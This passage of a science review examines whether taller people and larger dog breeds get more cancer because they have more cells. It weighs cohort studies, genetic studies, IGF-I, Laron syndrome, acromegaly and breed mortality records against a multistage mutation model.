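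The likely cause would be IGF-I, but its correlation with adult height is weak. Parra-Soto, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Does insulin-like growth factor moderate the association between height and risk*, reported a correlation of about 0.11 in more than 400,000 British adults. By a rough calculation, that is 4% or 5% more IGF-I per 10 cm of height, so skin cells would have to respond quite strongly to the hormone.

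Other cancers are also a problem for this explanation. Nunney cites an estimate of four driver mutations for melanoma and five to seven for other cancers of surface and lining tissues. The more mutations a cancer needs, the more faster cell division should raise its risk. Maciak and Michalak (2014), in *Cell size and cancer*, cite a model of bowel cancer in which 10% faster stem-cell division raises the risk 1.8-fold, about what six mutations would give. If bowel cells also divided 3.3% faster per 10 cm of height, the hazard ratio for colon cancer would be about 1.37 once the extra cells are included. The observed figures are 1.18 in Sweden and 1.25 in British women. The explanation therefore works only if height speeds up division more in the skin than in the bowel, which nobody seems to have shown.

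Sunlight doesn't easily explain the gap either. Radkiewicz and colleagues mention that a larger area of skin could receive more ultraviolet light in total, though they call this speculative. But each cell would receive no more than in a shorter person, and the prediction of 1.09 already includes the extra skin.

Thyroid cancer also fits the prediction poorly, but for a different reason, because the studies disagree. The pooled hazard ratio was 1.26, but the Korean cohort that Nunney used gave 1.54 for women and 1.35 for men, while the American one gave 1.03 and 1.10. The pooled European figures were 1.28 for women and 0.96 for men. A biological effect of height on cell number or cell division should not vary this much from country to country. The variation more likely comes from differences in how often doctors look for small thyroid tumours, although Nunney leaves the question open.

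After correcting for the number of comparisons, Nunney found only four significant differences between countries in 94 comparisons for women, and one in 42 for men. Three of the four concerned breast cancer, for which risk rose by 9% per 10 cm of height in the United States, 17% in Britain, 23% in the pooled European cohorts and 39% in Korea. Average height is the only term in the formula that would obviously differ between these populations, and it differs far too little to produce such a range. Because breast cancer is so common, it also strongly affects the overall figure for women.

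### Why men get more cancer than women

Men are taller than women, so they should have more cells and more cancer. With average heights of 175 cm and 162 cm and b = 2, the formula gives (175/162)^2, or 17% more cancer in men. A separate statistical estimate of height's contribution was 19%. But after excluding cancers of the sex organs and breast, men get about 35% to 55% more cancer than women. Nunney concludes that cell number explains about a third of the difference, though 17% is nearly half of 35%.

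This calculation probably understates the difference in cell number between men and women, because it assumes that a man and a woman of the same height have the same number of cells, and men usually have more lean tissue. Giovannucci notes that many organs are about twice as large in a moderately large man as in a moderately small woman. *Analysis of the height dependence of site-specific cancer risk* (Lin, 2016) used measured organ weights instead of height. Men's larger organs could account for 61% to 74% of their excess of pancreatic and lung cancer, but only 22% to 25% of their excess of kidney and brain cancer.

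The Swedish results vary even more from one cancer to the next. Radkiewicz and colleagues estimate that height accounts for 89% of men's excess of pancreatic cancer, 47% for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, 21% for rectal cancer and under 1% for cancer of the larynx, but 802% for melanoma. A share above 100% means that men would have less of the cancer than women if they were the same height. The melanoma figure is so large because men's excess of that cancer is only 6%.

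These shares cover 28 cancers. The researchers left out the other 11 because they were more common in women or became rarer with height, and these fit the explanation worst. Thyroid cancer is an extreme case, since Swedish men get its most common forms at about a third of the rate women do, despite being taller. Sex clearly affects cancer in ways unrelated to the number of cells.

Dogs show the same problem. In *The effect of body size and inbreeding on cancer mortality*, Nunney (2024) reports that the multistage model fits differences between breeds well. But the 2018 paper cites a 73% higher cancer rate in unneutered male dogs than in unneutered females, averaged over the five most common cancers apart from mammary cancer. Males are about 4% to 8% taller at the shoulder. Even if weight rose with the cube of height, they would have only 12% to 26% more cells.

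### Height and obesity

Some researchers think lifelong exposure to high levels of insulin and IGF-I explains why tall and obese people both get more cancer. If so, the cancers that rise most with height should tend to be those that rise most with obesity. The cell-number hypothesis does not predict this, because weight gained in adulthood comes mainly from fat cells growing larger, which adds few cells that could turn cancerous, and obesity probably causes cancer through inflammation and sex hormones.

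Nunney found no significant correlation across cancers between the effects of height and obesity on risk. The correlation was −0.02 in women and 0.33 in men, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This counts against a single hormonal cause for both effects, at least in women. The evidence for men is weaker because, with only 16 cancers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant. IGF-I could still link height to cancer while obesity works through something else.

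### Tests with measured organs

Fat-free mass includes a lot of muscle and bone, where cancer is rare. A stricter test would use the size of the organ in which each cancer starts. Lin did this two years before *Size matters*, calculating how much each organ's size increased with height and comparing this with the rise in the corresponding cancer. The organ data came mainly from Swiss, other European, Iranian and Thai samples, along with measurements of ovary size in 58,673 American women. Lin also gave a simple estimate, (170/160)^2 = 1.13.

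The prediction fell within the uncertainty of the cancer data in eight of 15 comparisons. It worked for the pancreas and liver in both sexes, for the brain in women, and for the lungs, thyroid and testes in men. It failed for the kidneys in both sexes, for the prostate, and for the lungs, womb, ovaries and thyroid in women. Lin concludes that organ mass partly explains the effect of height.

Eight out of 15 is a much weaker result than the overall match, but problems with the organ data may explain some of the failures. Estimates for the same organ often differed considerably between samples, and most weren't adjusted for age or body weight. Ovaries shrink with age, for example, so if the taller women in a sample are younger, height will seem to affect ovary size more than it does. Lin also counted a prediction as wrong if it fell outside the uncertainty of the cancer data, without allowing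 for the prediction's own uncertainty. The breast, which matters most for the overall figure in women, is missing because Lin found no data on how the weight of the milk-producing gland varies with height.

Studies have linked higher lean mass to both higher and lower cancer risk. *New role of fat-free mass in cancer risk linked with genetic predisposition* uses UK Biobank data and links more fat-free mass to more breast cancer after the menopause and more bowel cancer in men. Taller people have more fat-free mass, so this may partly reflect the height effect. In *Predicted lean body mass trajectories, and cancer risk*, people with low fat and high lean mass had a 16% lower cancer rate than people with low fat and low lean mass. Both findings may be right, because muscle in adults also reflects exercise and general health, and a person who builds muscle doesn't gain stem cells in the bowel.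 Lean mass is probably a reasonable guide to cell number when comparing people of different heights, but a poor one when comparing people of different fitness.

### The objection from cell size

The formula assumes that tall people have more cells rather than bigger ones. Maciak (2022), in *Cell size, body size and Peto’s paradox*, criticises Nunney and others for attributing differences in body size to cell number alone. The assumption rests largely on a study that found little change in the size of most cell types across mammals, but whose red blood cell data covered only 74 species. Using 298 records for mammals and 393 for birds, Maciak found that larger species have larger red blood cells.

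Larger cells tend to divide more slowly, and Maciak and Michalak argue that this is partly why big animals avoid cancer. They accept that tall people get more cancer, but attribute the increase to hormones that make cells divide faster.

For human height, the objection seems minor. In the steeper of the two mammal estimates, red blood cell area rises with body mass to the power 0.062. If the same relationship held among people, someone 13% heavier would have cells less than 1% larger in area, so nearly all of the extra tissue would still be extra cells. It is also doubtful that red blood cells represent other cells well, since in mammals they have no nucleus, cannot divide and vary in size largely independently of other cells. A direct answer would require measuring stem cells in tall and short people.

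Maciak proposes testing the role of cell size by comparing animals that weigh the same. Researchers have bred lines of mice with high and low metabolic rates but equal body weight, and the lines differ in cell size in some tissues. In unpublished data from 12 mice, bowel cancer developed more in the high-metabolism line. But these mice also have larger internal organs, weaker immune responses and more oxidative damage, so the result can't yet be attributed to the size or number of their cells.

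## What genes and growth hormones show about the cause

Extra cells could explain the whole effect of height on cancer risk, but so could anything else that raises the risk by about 10% for each 10 cm. Some researchers attribute the effect to growth signals such as IGF-I, which makes cells divide and stops damaged cells from self-destructing. People with more IGF-I may therefore both grow taller and accumulate driver mutations faster. Other researchers attribute the effect to childhood conditions, because good food and few infections make children taller and might separately raise their cancer risk decades later.

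These causes are hard to separate in cohort studies because they tend to occur in the same people. A well-fed child may make more IGF-I, grow taller and end up with more cells. Researchers can separate some of the causes by studying inherited variants and rare hormone disorders.

### Inherited height as a natural experiment

Mendelian randomization uses inherited differences in height in place of measured height. A parent who carries one height-increasing variant and one ordinary version of a gene is equally likely to pass on either. The child's diet, infections and family income can't change which one the child gets, so inheritance is rather like a trial in which chance assigns some children to be slightly taller.

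Researchers estimate how much a genetic variant adds to height and how much it changes the odds of cancer, then divide the change in odds by the change in height. For example, if a variant added 0.5 cm and raised the odds by 0.5% (invented numbers), the result would be 1% per centimetre, or about 10% per 10 cm. One variant has too small an effect to give a reliable answer, so researchers average the results from hundreds or thousands.

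The answer is valid only if the variants affect height, are no more common in people prone to cancer for other reasons, and affect cancer only through height.

### Height variants and cancer

Ong, An and colleagues (2018), in *Height and overall cancer risk and mortality*, used 2,059 genetic variants linked to height to study cancer in UK Biobank, a study of half a million British adults. They compared 46,155 people who had had cancer with 264,638 who had not. Their results, converted to 10 cm of extra inherited height, correspond to 11% higher odds of cancer overall, with increases of 15% in women and 6% in men. The odds of dying of cancer were about 9% higher. The result hardly changed when they kept only the 1,267 variants with no link to smoking, weight, alcohol, tea or coffee.

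These figures are close to the pooled estimates from cohort studies, which were 15% for women and 10% for men. The effect is still stronger in women, so the difference doesn't come from men exaggerating their height in questionnaires. The gap is nine percentage points, again much wider than the two points expected from cell numbers.

*Association between Adult Height and Risk of Colorectal, Lung, and Prostate Cancer* (Khankari, Shu and colleagues, 2016) used 423 genetic variants and data from international cancer consortia to study individual cancers. The table shows its odds ratios beside the pooled results of ordinary cohort studies, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

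| Cancer | People with it | People without it | Inherited height, per 10 cm | Cohorts, per 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 16,003 | 46,525 | 1.19 (1.07 to 1.33) | 1.17 |
| Colorectal | 5,100 | 4,831 | 1.58 (1.14 to 2.18) | 1.12 |
| Lung | 12,537 | 17,285 | 1.10 (1.00 to 1.22) | 1.06 |
| Prostate | 14,160 | 12,724 | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.15) | 1.07 |

The colorectal figure is probably much too high because the sample was small. Khankari and colleagues cite a 2015 study with more than 10,000 cases and as many controls, in which the increase was only 7%.

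Prostate cancer fits neither explanation well. Ong and colleagues also found no effect of inherited height on it. Extra cells should raise the risk by about 11% per 10 cm of height. The hormone explanation also predicts an increase, because men with more IGF-I get more prostate cancer. Neither study rules out a small increase.

The largest and newest study is *Insights from the largest diverse ancestry sex-specific disease map* (Papadopoulou, Litkowski and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether a score built from 6,797 genetic variants linked to height was associated with 1,768 diseases and other traits in up to 840,000 people, mostly of European ancestry. People with higher scores had more breast cancer. The odds of colorectal cancer rose by only 2% per standard deviation of the score, which did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance.

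Papadopoulou and colleagues contrast this with the clearer links in earlier work, but the difference may come mostly from the units. One standard deviation of the score corresponds to much less than 10 cm of height. If it corresponds to 3 or 4 cm, which is plausible given how well such scores predict height, the increase is 5% to 7% per 10 cm, close to the 2015 result.

### Comparing brothers and sisters

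Genetic variants aren't distributed entirely at random across a population. Regions differ in both ancestry and wealth, tall people tend to have children with each other, and parents' genes can affect the home they provide. These patterns can distort estimates of a variant's effect. In an earlier study, the apparent effect of height variants on education shrank greatly when researchers compared siblings.

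Full siblings have the same parents, so differences in the variants they inherit are due to chance alone. Howe, Brumpton and colleagues (2022), in *Taller height and risk of coronary heart disease and cancer*, used this fact to study 78,988 siblings, about half from UK Biobank and half from HUNT, a health survey in Norway. Within families, each extra standard deviation of inherited height, 6 to 7 cm, raised the odds of cancer by 18% (95% confidence interval 3% to 34%). When they ignored family membership, the increase was 9% (2% to 16%).

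The intervals overlap too much to suggest that family background had masked half of the effect. The sibling result also rests mainly on the British data, where the increase was 21%. In Norway it was 12%, with an interval that included zero. The Norwegian cases came from questionnaires, so anyone who died of cancer before filling one in is missing. Ong, Howe and Papadopoulou and their colleagues all used UK Biobank, so their results partly rest on the same data.

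### What is left of the childhood explanation

People with gene variants that make them taller get about as much extra cancer per centimetre as tall people in general. These variants are unrelated to what people ate as children, so this is strong evidence against childhood conditions as the main explanation for the link between height and cancer.

Genetic studies measure the cancer risk that comes with inherited height. Height gained from better food in childhood could carry a different risk, so these studies don't show that childhood conditions are irrelevant.

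In *Quantifying the impact of early life growth adversity on later life health*, Goldman-Pham, Alter and colleagues (2025) isolated those centimetres by predicting each person's height from their genes and subtracting the prediction from their measured height. Among 4,582 young British adults, those who had grown up in deprived areas, been born early or lived with smokers tended to fall further short of their predicted height. Among 483,385 people in UK Biobank, each 5.2 cm of shortfall was associated with an 11% higher death rate overall and a 25% higher death rate from coronary heart disease.

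A hard childhood therefore seems to leave people both shorter and less healthy. For most diseases, this would make tall people look healthier than their height alone makes them. Cancer could be an exception, but Goldman-Pham and colleagues did not report cancer deaths separately. That figure would be very useful, since cancer caused about half of the UK Biobank deaths that Ong and colleagues counted.

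Researchers have used short legs relative to the trunk as a sign of poor early growth, so a childhood cause might show up more in leg length than in trunk length. Howe and colleagues found that the two had similar effects on cancer, but they had too few cases to be confident.

### Why height variants can't separate cells from hormones

A variant that makes a child taller by strengthening growth signals could also make cells in the bowel divide faster, and Mendelian randomization would count all of the carriers' extra cancer as an effect of height. This error is plausible because, as Ong and colleagues point out, height variants act through many biological pathways, some of which cancers also use.

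To check for such side effects, Khankari and colleagues removed 36 variants with suspected effects on other traits, and the results barely changed. Both teams also used Egger regression, a statistical test for variants that change cancer risk by more than expected from their effect on height, and found no sign of them. But the test assumes that a variant's side effects are unrelated to the size of its effect on height. If a growth signal raises height and cancer risk in proportion, the data look exactly as they would if height were the cause.

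Searches for cancer genes have found several gene variants linked to height. Nunney concludes from the cell-number hypothesis that if these variants raise cancer risk only by making people larger, they reveal little about how cancer works.

Howe and colleagues found that taller people in UK Biobank had slightly more IGF-I in their blood, but people with genetic variants for greater height did not. An increase of one standard deviation in inherited height changed IGF-I by −0.005 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.035 to 0.025). Inherited height therefore raises cancer risk without noticeably raising adult IGF-I.

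The participants were about 40 to 70 years old, so this doesn't show what happened earlier in life. Growth hormone and IGF-I peak between the ages of 10 and 20, according to the review *The Growth Hormone Receptor*. Khankari and colleagues suggest that adult height may reflect a person's total exposure to IGF-I in the womb, childhood and adolescence.

Growing larger does not in itself add many divisions to each line of cells, though. A woman 10 cm taller is predicted to have 13% more cells, which requires only about 0.18 extra rounds of division per line, since 2^0.18 is 1.13. Decades of tissue renewal involve far more divisions than that. Growth signals in youth could therefore affect cancer risk apart from cell number only if they also sped up renewal, kept damaged cells alive or had some other lasting effect.

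### IGF-I in the blood

IGF-I probably causes some cancer. Parra-Soto and colleagues cite research that links bowel cancer to blood levels of IGF-I and to inherited variants that alter those levels. Nunney cites a study in which people with more IGF-I had faster cell division in the lining of the colon, and other studies that linked higher IGF-I levels to faster growth of skin and connective-tissue cells in culture.

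Parra-Soto and colleagues tested whether height matters more in people with high IGF-I, using data from 414,923 adults in UK Biobank, and found no difference by IGF-I level. This is weaker evidence against IGF-I than it seems, because faster cell division should multiply everyone's cancer risk by the same factor. The ratio of risk between tall and short people would then be the same at high and low IGF-I, even if the hormone were a powerful cause. A better test of whether IGF-I explains the effect of height would adjust for IGF-I and see whether the effect shrinks.

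Adjusting for IGF-I probably wouldn't shrink the link between height and cancer much. The weak correlation that Parra-Soto and colleagues report implies that people who are 10 cm taller have, on average, about 0.17 standard deviations more IGF-I. Even if a full standard deviation raised cancer risk by 20%, which is a generous assumption, that difference would raise it by only about 3%. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because one blood sample is an imprecise measure of decades of exposure.

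### Laron syndrome

People with Laron syndrome have a defective growth hormone receptor. Their bodies make growth hormone but barely respond to it, so they have very little IGF-I and remain very short.

The best-known group of people with growth hormone receptor deficiency lives in Ecuador. *Growth hormone receptor deficiency is associated with a major reduction in pro-aging signaling* (Guevara-Aguirre and colleagues, 2011) covers 22 years of observation. According to Scientific American, one of the 99 patients had cancer, which was not fatal. The rate of cancer diagnoses over the same period was 17% among people from the same villages without the mutation.

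An international survey, *Patients with congenital deficiency of IGF-I seem protected* (2007), covered 222 people born with low IGF-I because of Laron syndrome or related disorders. None had cancer, compared with 9% to 24% of the 338 relatives surveyed. Steuerman and colleagues conducted another worldwide survey, *Congenital IGF1 deficiency tends to confer protection against post-natal development of malignancies* (2011), and also concluded that the deficiency tends to protect against cancer. The two surveys probably share many patients.

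Short people have fewer cells, so some of this protection should come from size alone. Nunney gives average adult heights in Laron syndrome of about 118 cm for women and 124 cm for men. The formula that predicts the ordinary effect of height gives:

- Women: (118/162)^2.05 = 0.52
- Men: (124/175)^1.86 = 0.53

Cell number alone should therefore roughly halve the risk. At the villagers' rate of 17%, 99 people would have about 17 cancers, and halving the risk would leave about nine. If nine cases were expected, one or none would occur by chance only about once in 700 times. An error in the formula is also unlikely to explain the shortfall, because even if cell number grew with the cube of height, about six cases would still be expected.

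Age is a more serious problem. The 17% is not adjusted for age, and if the patients were younger than their neighbours, they had less time to develop cancer. If that alone halved the expected number again, to about four, chance would produce one case or none about 7% of the time. The international survey has the same weakness, because its relatives included first- and second-degree family members, categories that include parents and grandparents. Maciak also notes that the Ecuadorian study included only people aged ten or over, because many patients had died in childhood. The survivors may not be typical of all patients.

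The protection still looks larger than cell number can explain. At face value, the Ecuadorian figures put the patients' risk at about a seventeenth of normal. For a cancer that needs four driver mutations, cells dividing about 42% more slowly could explain the protection that remains after allowing for fewer cells. There are other possible explanations. The patients had much less insulin than their relatives, and when Guevara-Aguirre and colleagues exposed cells to the patients' blood serum, the cells changed their gene activity in ways that help protect against damage.

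Laron syndrome shows that a severe lack of growth signals can prevent cancer. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary differences in height, which are associated with only slight differences in IGF-I.

### Acromegaly

Acromegaly is nearly the reverse of Laron syndrome. A usually benign tumour of the pituitary gland releases too much growth hormone, which raises IGF-I. The condition mostly begins in adulthood, after the long bones have stopped growing, so patients have high IGF-I without becoming taller. If adult IGF-I explained why taller people have a higher risk of cancer, people with acromegaly should get considerably more cancer.

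Some studies of people with acromegaly report more cancer than in the general population, especially of the bowel and thyroid, while others find no overall increase. Doctors examine these patients more often, which turns up tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed. Treatment also lowers their hormone levels, and the heart disease that often accompanies untreated acromegaly can kill patients before a cancer appears.

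Still, a very strong effect should be visible despite all this. If cells divided 42% faster throughout life, a cancer with four driver mutations would become about four times as common, and studies of acromegaly have not found an increase close to that for cancer as a whole. The comparison isn't exact, since patients usually have excess hormone for only part of their lives, and cells may not respond as strongly to a surplus as to a shortage. Acromegaly also enlarges some internal organs, so even a clear increase in cancer might be partly due to extra cells.

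### How much each cause could explain

In women, cancer risk rises by about 15% per 10 cm of height in both cohort studies and studies of inherited variants, which leaves little for childhood conditions to explain. In men, the cohort estimate is 10% and the genetic estimate is 6%, so childhood conditions or other differences between tall and short men might account for a few percentage points. But the genetic estimate for men could be anywhere from 1% to 11%, so the gap may be due to chance.

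By the calculation above, adult IGF-I could account for perhaps three points. It seems to account for almost none of the inherited effect, because the gene variants that affect height barely change IGF-I levels.

Most of the effect, around 12 of the 15 points in women, is therefore left to be explained by extra cells, growth signals earlier in life, or both. Extra cells are predicted to add 13 points, so they could explain the remainder alone. This is the simplest explanation, but none of these studies measured how many cells people had or how fast those cells divided. Geneticists could help separate the two causes by comparing variants that strengthen growth hormone signals with variants that add height in other ways. If both kinds raised cancer risk equally per centimetre, extra cells would be the more likely cause.

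## Death records of small and large dog breeds

Lean body mass rarely differs more than twofold between people of the same sex, so any effect of cell number on their cancer risk is small and easy to confuse with other causes. Dog breeds range from a 2.1 kg Chihuahua to a 77 kg mastiff, a more than 35-fold difference in weight. If having more cells raises cancer risk, the effect should be much easier to see in dogs.

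The drawback is the quality of the records. Dogs have no death certificates, so researchers depend on hospital files and on what owners remember.

### Three sets of records

The American records come from teaching hospitals. Fleming, Creevy and Promislow (2011), in *Mortality in North American dogs from 1984 to 2004*, sorted the deaths of 74,556 dogs by the organ affected and the type of disease. These hospitals can investigate a sick dog thoroughly, so their diagnoses are probably the most reliable. However, according to Whole Dog Journal's *A Study of Breed-Related Causes of Death in Dogs*, the 27 hospitals may see more severe and unusual cases than ordinary vets do. Dogs in such hospitals also tend to die young. Lewis, Wiles and colleagues (2018), in *Longevity and mortality in Kennel Club registered dog breeds in the UK*, cite a median age at death for miniature poodles of 9.3 years in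 American referral hospitals and 14.2 years in ordinary British practices.

The British records come from owners. For *Methods and mortality results of a health survey of purebred dogs in the UK*, Adams, Evans and colleagues (2010) sent about 58,000 questionnaires to members of breed clubs, asking about every dog that had died in the previous ten years. Owners returned 24% of them and reported 15,881 deaths, of which they attributed 27% to cancer, 18% to old age and 11% to heart conditions. Response rates ranged from 4.5% to 64.7% across breeds. The Kennel Club/British Small Animal Veterinary Association's *Summary results of the Purebred Dog Health Survey for all breeds* therefore advises caution with the breed figures. It also lists "unspecified" as the most common kind of cancer.

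In Finland, owners enter their dogs' deaths in the kennel club's public database. *How size and genetic diversity shape lifespan across breeds of purebred dogs* (Kraus, Snyder-Mackler and Promislow, 2023) uses this database to study more than 40,000 dogs of 118 breeds, and corrects an error that affects most dog records. If a breed became popular in 2015 and a researcher collects its death records in 2020, most of the recorded dogs will have died before they were five, because the longer-lived ones are still alive. The breed then looks short-lived, and cancers of old age are missing from its records.

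The Finnish team avoided this by using only dogs born between 1988 and 2002, nearly all of which had died. In a summary of the study, *How Size and Genetic Diversity Shape Lifespan Across Breeds*, Kraus reports that the error had shortened some breeds' apparent lifespans by up to three years. The error was largest in small breeds and in breeds that were becoming more popular.

### How far to trust a cancer share

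The share of deaths due to cancer depends heavily on who keeps the records. Lewis and colleagues cite 14.5% for Danish pedigree dogs and 16.5% for dogs in ordinary British veterinary practices, compared with 27% reported by British breed-club members. *Lifespan of companion dogs seen in three independent primary care veterinary clinics*, a study of American practices, reports that cancer accounted for 45.5% of deaths with a known type of disease. Nearly half of all deaths in the study had no known type, and including them lowers the share to 24%.

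Comparing breeds within one set of records is safer if the errors don't depend on size, but some probably do. Finnish owners of small dogs were more likely to report old age as the cause of death, and some of those dogs may have had undiagnosed tumours. In a 2014 survey of British owners, Lewis and colleagues found that only 5.6% of 5,663 dead dogs had a post-mortem. Missing these tumours would make small breeds look better protected from cancer than they are.

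Owners' memories are another source of error. Brøgger, Børresen and colleagues received 21,157 completed questionnaires from Danish owners for *Investigating the national cause of death in dogs from 2013 to 2023*, and noted that owners reported more deaths from the later years. This error probably affects all breeds about equally.

### The rise and fall with size

Despite these problems, breeds rank similarly in all three countries. Nunney combined the American, British and Finnish records, which together cover 146 breeds, in *The effect of body size and inbreeding on cancer mortality*. Among the 36 breeds present in all three, the correlation in cancer share was 0.74 between the United States and Britain, 0.74 between Britain and Finland, and 0.59 between the United States and Finland.

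Cancer causes at most 10% of deaths in Chihuahuas, Pomeranians and Pekinese. The share of deaths from cancer rises with weight up to about 30 to 40 kg, then levels off and falls. Among the 85 breeds with records from at least two countries, six of the nine with the highest shares, including the top three, weigh between 29 and 42 kg. The three breeds above 60 kg have lower shares.

Giant dogs have less time to get cancer, so the fall among giant breeds may not contradict the cell-number hypothesis. *Incidence rates of the most common canine tumors*, based on the Swiss cancer registry, puts the peak rate of malignant tumours at 11 years. O’Neill, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *Giant dog breeds under primary veterinary care in the UK*, found that half of giant-breed dogs had died by 8.9 years. Many of them die of something else before the ages at which cancer is most common.

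### Nunney's formula

Every dog dies of something, so the cancer share of deaths in a group followed to the end of its life is also the chance that a dog in that group eventually dies of cancer. This makes it possible to compare the share with the lifetime risk in the multistage model. Nunney assumed that the number of cells at risk is proportional to body weight, which gives:

p = A × W × T^M

Here p is the cancer share, W is the breed's weight in kilograms, T is its lifespan in years and M is the number of driver mutations. The constant A combines the number of cells at risk per kilogram with their rates of mutation and division.

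Nunney used the lifespan expected from each breed's weight rather than its actual lifespan, which would distort the result because cancer shortens the lives of breeds prone to it. Data on 81 British breeds and seven groups of American breeds gave almost the same relationship between weight and lifespan. Pooling the data gave T = 13.3 − 0.08W, where T is expected lifespan in years and W is weight in kilograms, so expected lifespan falls by 0.8 years for each extra 10 kg.

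With four driver mutations, the fit to the 85 breeds is:

p = 7.84 × 10^−7 × W × (13.3 − 0.08W)^4

For a 5 kg dog, T is 12.9 years and T^4 is about 27,700. Multiplying by 5 and by 7.84 × 10^−7 gives 0.109, or about 11%.

| Weight | Expected lifespan | Predicted cancer share | Cells at risk, compared with a 5 kg dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 12.9 years | 11% | 1 |
| 10 kg | 12.5 years | 19% | 2 |
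| 20 kg | 11.7 years | 29% | 4 |
| 35 kg | 10.5 years | 33% | 7 |
| 50 kg | 9.3 years | 29% | 10 |
| 70 kg | 7.7 years | 19% | 14 |

A 35 kg dog has seven times as many cells as a 5 kg dog, but its shorter life multiplies its cancer risk by (10.5/12.9)^4, or 0.44, so its share of deaths from cancer is about three times as high. A 70 kg dog has twice as many cells as a 35 kg dog, but its shorter life multiplies the risk by 0.29, so the share falls to 19%. At any given age, the 70 kg dog would still have twice the risk of the 35 kg dog.

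Differentiating the formula gives the weight at which the share peaks. Writing the lifespan as a − bW:

dp/dW = A × (a − bW)^3 × (a − 5bW)

This is zero when W = a/(5b), which is 13.3/0.4, or about 33 kg. At that weight, a dog that is 1% heavier has 1% more cells, which raises its risk by 1%. Its life is also 0.25% shorter, which cancels the increase by lowering its risk by 1%, because risk is proportional to the fourth power of lifespan.

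In the new British data, O'Neill and colleagues found that tumours caused 12.4% of 1,068 deaths in giant breeds, much less than the 30% the formula predicts for their median adult weight of 48.8 kg. Part of the gap comes from the type of record, since ordinary British practices report a low share of tumour deaths for dogs in general. The second most common cause of death was "collapse", at 9.5%, and some of those dogs may have had undiagnosed tumours. O'Neill and colleagues consider it uncertain whether giant breeds are prone to cancer overall. If the formula is right, such a tendency would be hard to detect from death records, because a 50 kg dog has the same predicted share of tumour deaths as a 20 kg dog.

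### What the fit says about driver mutations

Nunney also tested other values of M and mixtures of cancers with different values. M = 4 fitted best in the American and British data and in the 85 breeds combined. M = 5 fitted slightly better in the Finnish data, and M = 3 in the 36 breeds found in all three countries, but both differences were too small to matter. Values of 2 and 6 fitted clearly worse in every set. Averaging related breeds into 16 groups gave M = 4 again and almost the same constant, so the result doesn't depend on a few large families of breeds.

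The number of driver mutations, M, was estimated from the fit, without counting mutations in the dogs. The estimate depends largely on the weight at which the cancer share peaks, which the formula gives as a/((M + 1)b). This is 42 kg for three driver mutations, 33 kg for four and 28 kg for five. Anything else that moves the peak also changes the estimate of M.

For example, Kraus and colleagues' Finnish data relate weight (W) to average rather than median lifespan (T) by T = 10.0 − 0.07W. With that line, four driver mutations (M = 4) would put the peak at 29 kg, and a peak at 33 kg would need an M of about 3.3.

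The estimate also assumes that the number of cells at risk is directly proportional to weight. If it increased with weight to the power 0.75, the peak with three driver mutations would still be at 33 kg, but the rise from 5 to 35 kg would be about 2.3-fold instead of threefold. Breeds vary so much that the two curves would be hard to tell apart.

The correlation between the formula's predictions and the observed cancer shares is 0.66 in the United States, 0.43 in Britain, 0.45 in Finland and 0.61 for the 85 breeds combined. The formula therefore accounts for between 19% and 43% of the variation. Nunney attributes much of the rest to how the data were collected. But a breed's cancer share in the United States, which has a correlation of 0.74 with its share in Britain, is a better predictor of the British share than the breed's weight is. Much of the variation that the formula misses must therefore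 come from real differences between breeds.

Nunney also argues on separate grounds that four is a plausible number of driver mutations. If evolution left wolves and people with about the same risk of dying of a given cancer while they are still breeding, people should need more driver mutations because they are larger and live longer. Suppose people have twice as many cells as wolves, breed for five times as long and need five driver mutations where wolves need four. The risks then match if each cell line divides about every 23 days, which is realistic. This is a weak test of the number four, though, because other numbers also give division rates that are not absurd. The same calculation gives a division about every five days if people need four mutations and wolves three, and about every 114 days if people need six and wolves five.

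The rise of cancer with age gives another rough estimate of M. *Lifetime prevalence of malignant and benign tumours in companion dogs* (Schwartz, Urfer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed living American dogs and found that 0.6% of those aged 3 to 5 had had a malignant tumour, compared with 5.8% of those aged 10 or 11. The share rose with roughly the 2.5th power of age. The power should equal M if dogs always survived their cancers and M − 1 if the cancers killed them quickly, so M would be between 2.5 and 3.5. The true value could be higher, because owners of old dogs may not want extensive tests, leaving some tumours undiagnosed.

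Death records are therefore consistent with dog cancers typically needing three to five driver mutations, with four as a reasonable central estimate. They also show that giant breeds' short lives are enough to explain their lower share of deaths from cancer, without assuming better cancer suppression.

### Comparing dogs of the same age

The cell-number hypothesis is about cancer risk at a given age, which the share of deaths due to cancer can't measure. The Dog Aging Project, a long-term study of American pets, comes closer to measuring it. Schwartz and colleagues used its first survey, in which the owners of 27,541 living dogs reported any tumours that a vet had diagnosed. Only 3% of the dogs had had a malignant tumour. This is far below the share of deaths due to cancer because half of the dogs were seven or younger and the survey left out dogs that had died.

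The table compares the results with predictions based on cell number alone. The last column uses rough guesses of the average weight in each of the five classes (6, 15, 25, 35 and 50 kg).

| Weight class | Dogs with a malignant tumour, per 1,000 | Ratio to smallest class, adjusted for age | Ratio predicted from cell number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 kg | 17.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 to 20 kg | 23.8 | 1.65 | 2.5 |
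| 20 to 30 kg | 35.4 | 2.92 | 4.2 |
| 30 to 40 kg | 42.4 | 3.67 | 5.8 |
| 40 kg and over | 28.5 | 2.99 | 8.3 |

Cancer rises with size at a given age up to 40 kg, but by only about two thirds as much as predicted. For giant dogs, the ratio is little more than a third of the prediction. Adjusting for age removes a bit under half of the drop between large and giant dogs, so the youth of the giant dogs explains some of it. Chance could explain the rest, since the uncertainty ranges overlap. (The published range for giant dogs, 1.23 to 4.02, is lopsided and probably contains a misprint. The lower end should be about 2.2.)

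A survey of living dogs also misses dogs that have already died of cancer. If large dogs tend to get more rapidly fatal cancers, the true effect of size is bigger than it appears in the table. Alternatively, the number of cells at risk may grow more slowly than body weight. A study that followed healthy dogs and counted new cancers could distinguish between these explanations, and the Dog Aging Project is collecting the necessary data.

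Nam, White and colleagues (2024) analysed the same dogs in *Dog size and patterns of disease history across the canine age spectrum*, but also counted benign tumours. After adjustment for age, the share of dogs that had ever had a tumour was 40% higher for each extra 13 kg of body weight. The effect of size was somewhat stronger in older dogs. If big dogs had more tumours only because they have more cells, the ratio of their tumour rate to that of small dogs should be the same at every age. The increase in this ratio with age suggests that big dogs also age faster, although the change was small.

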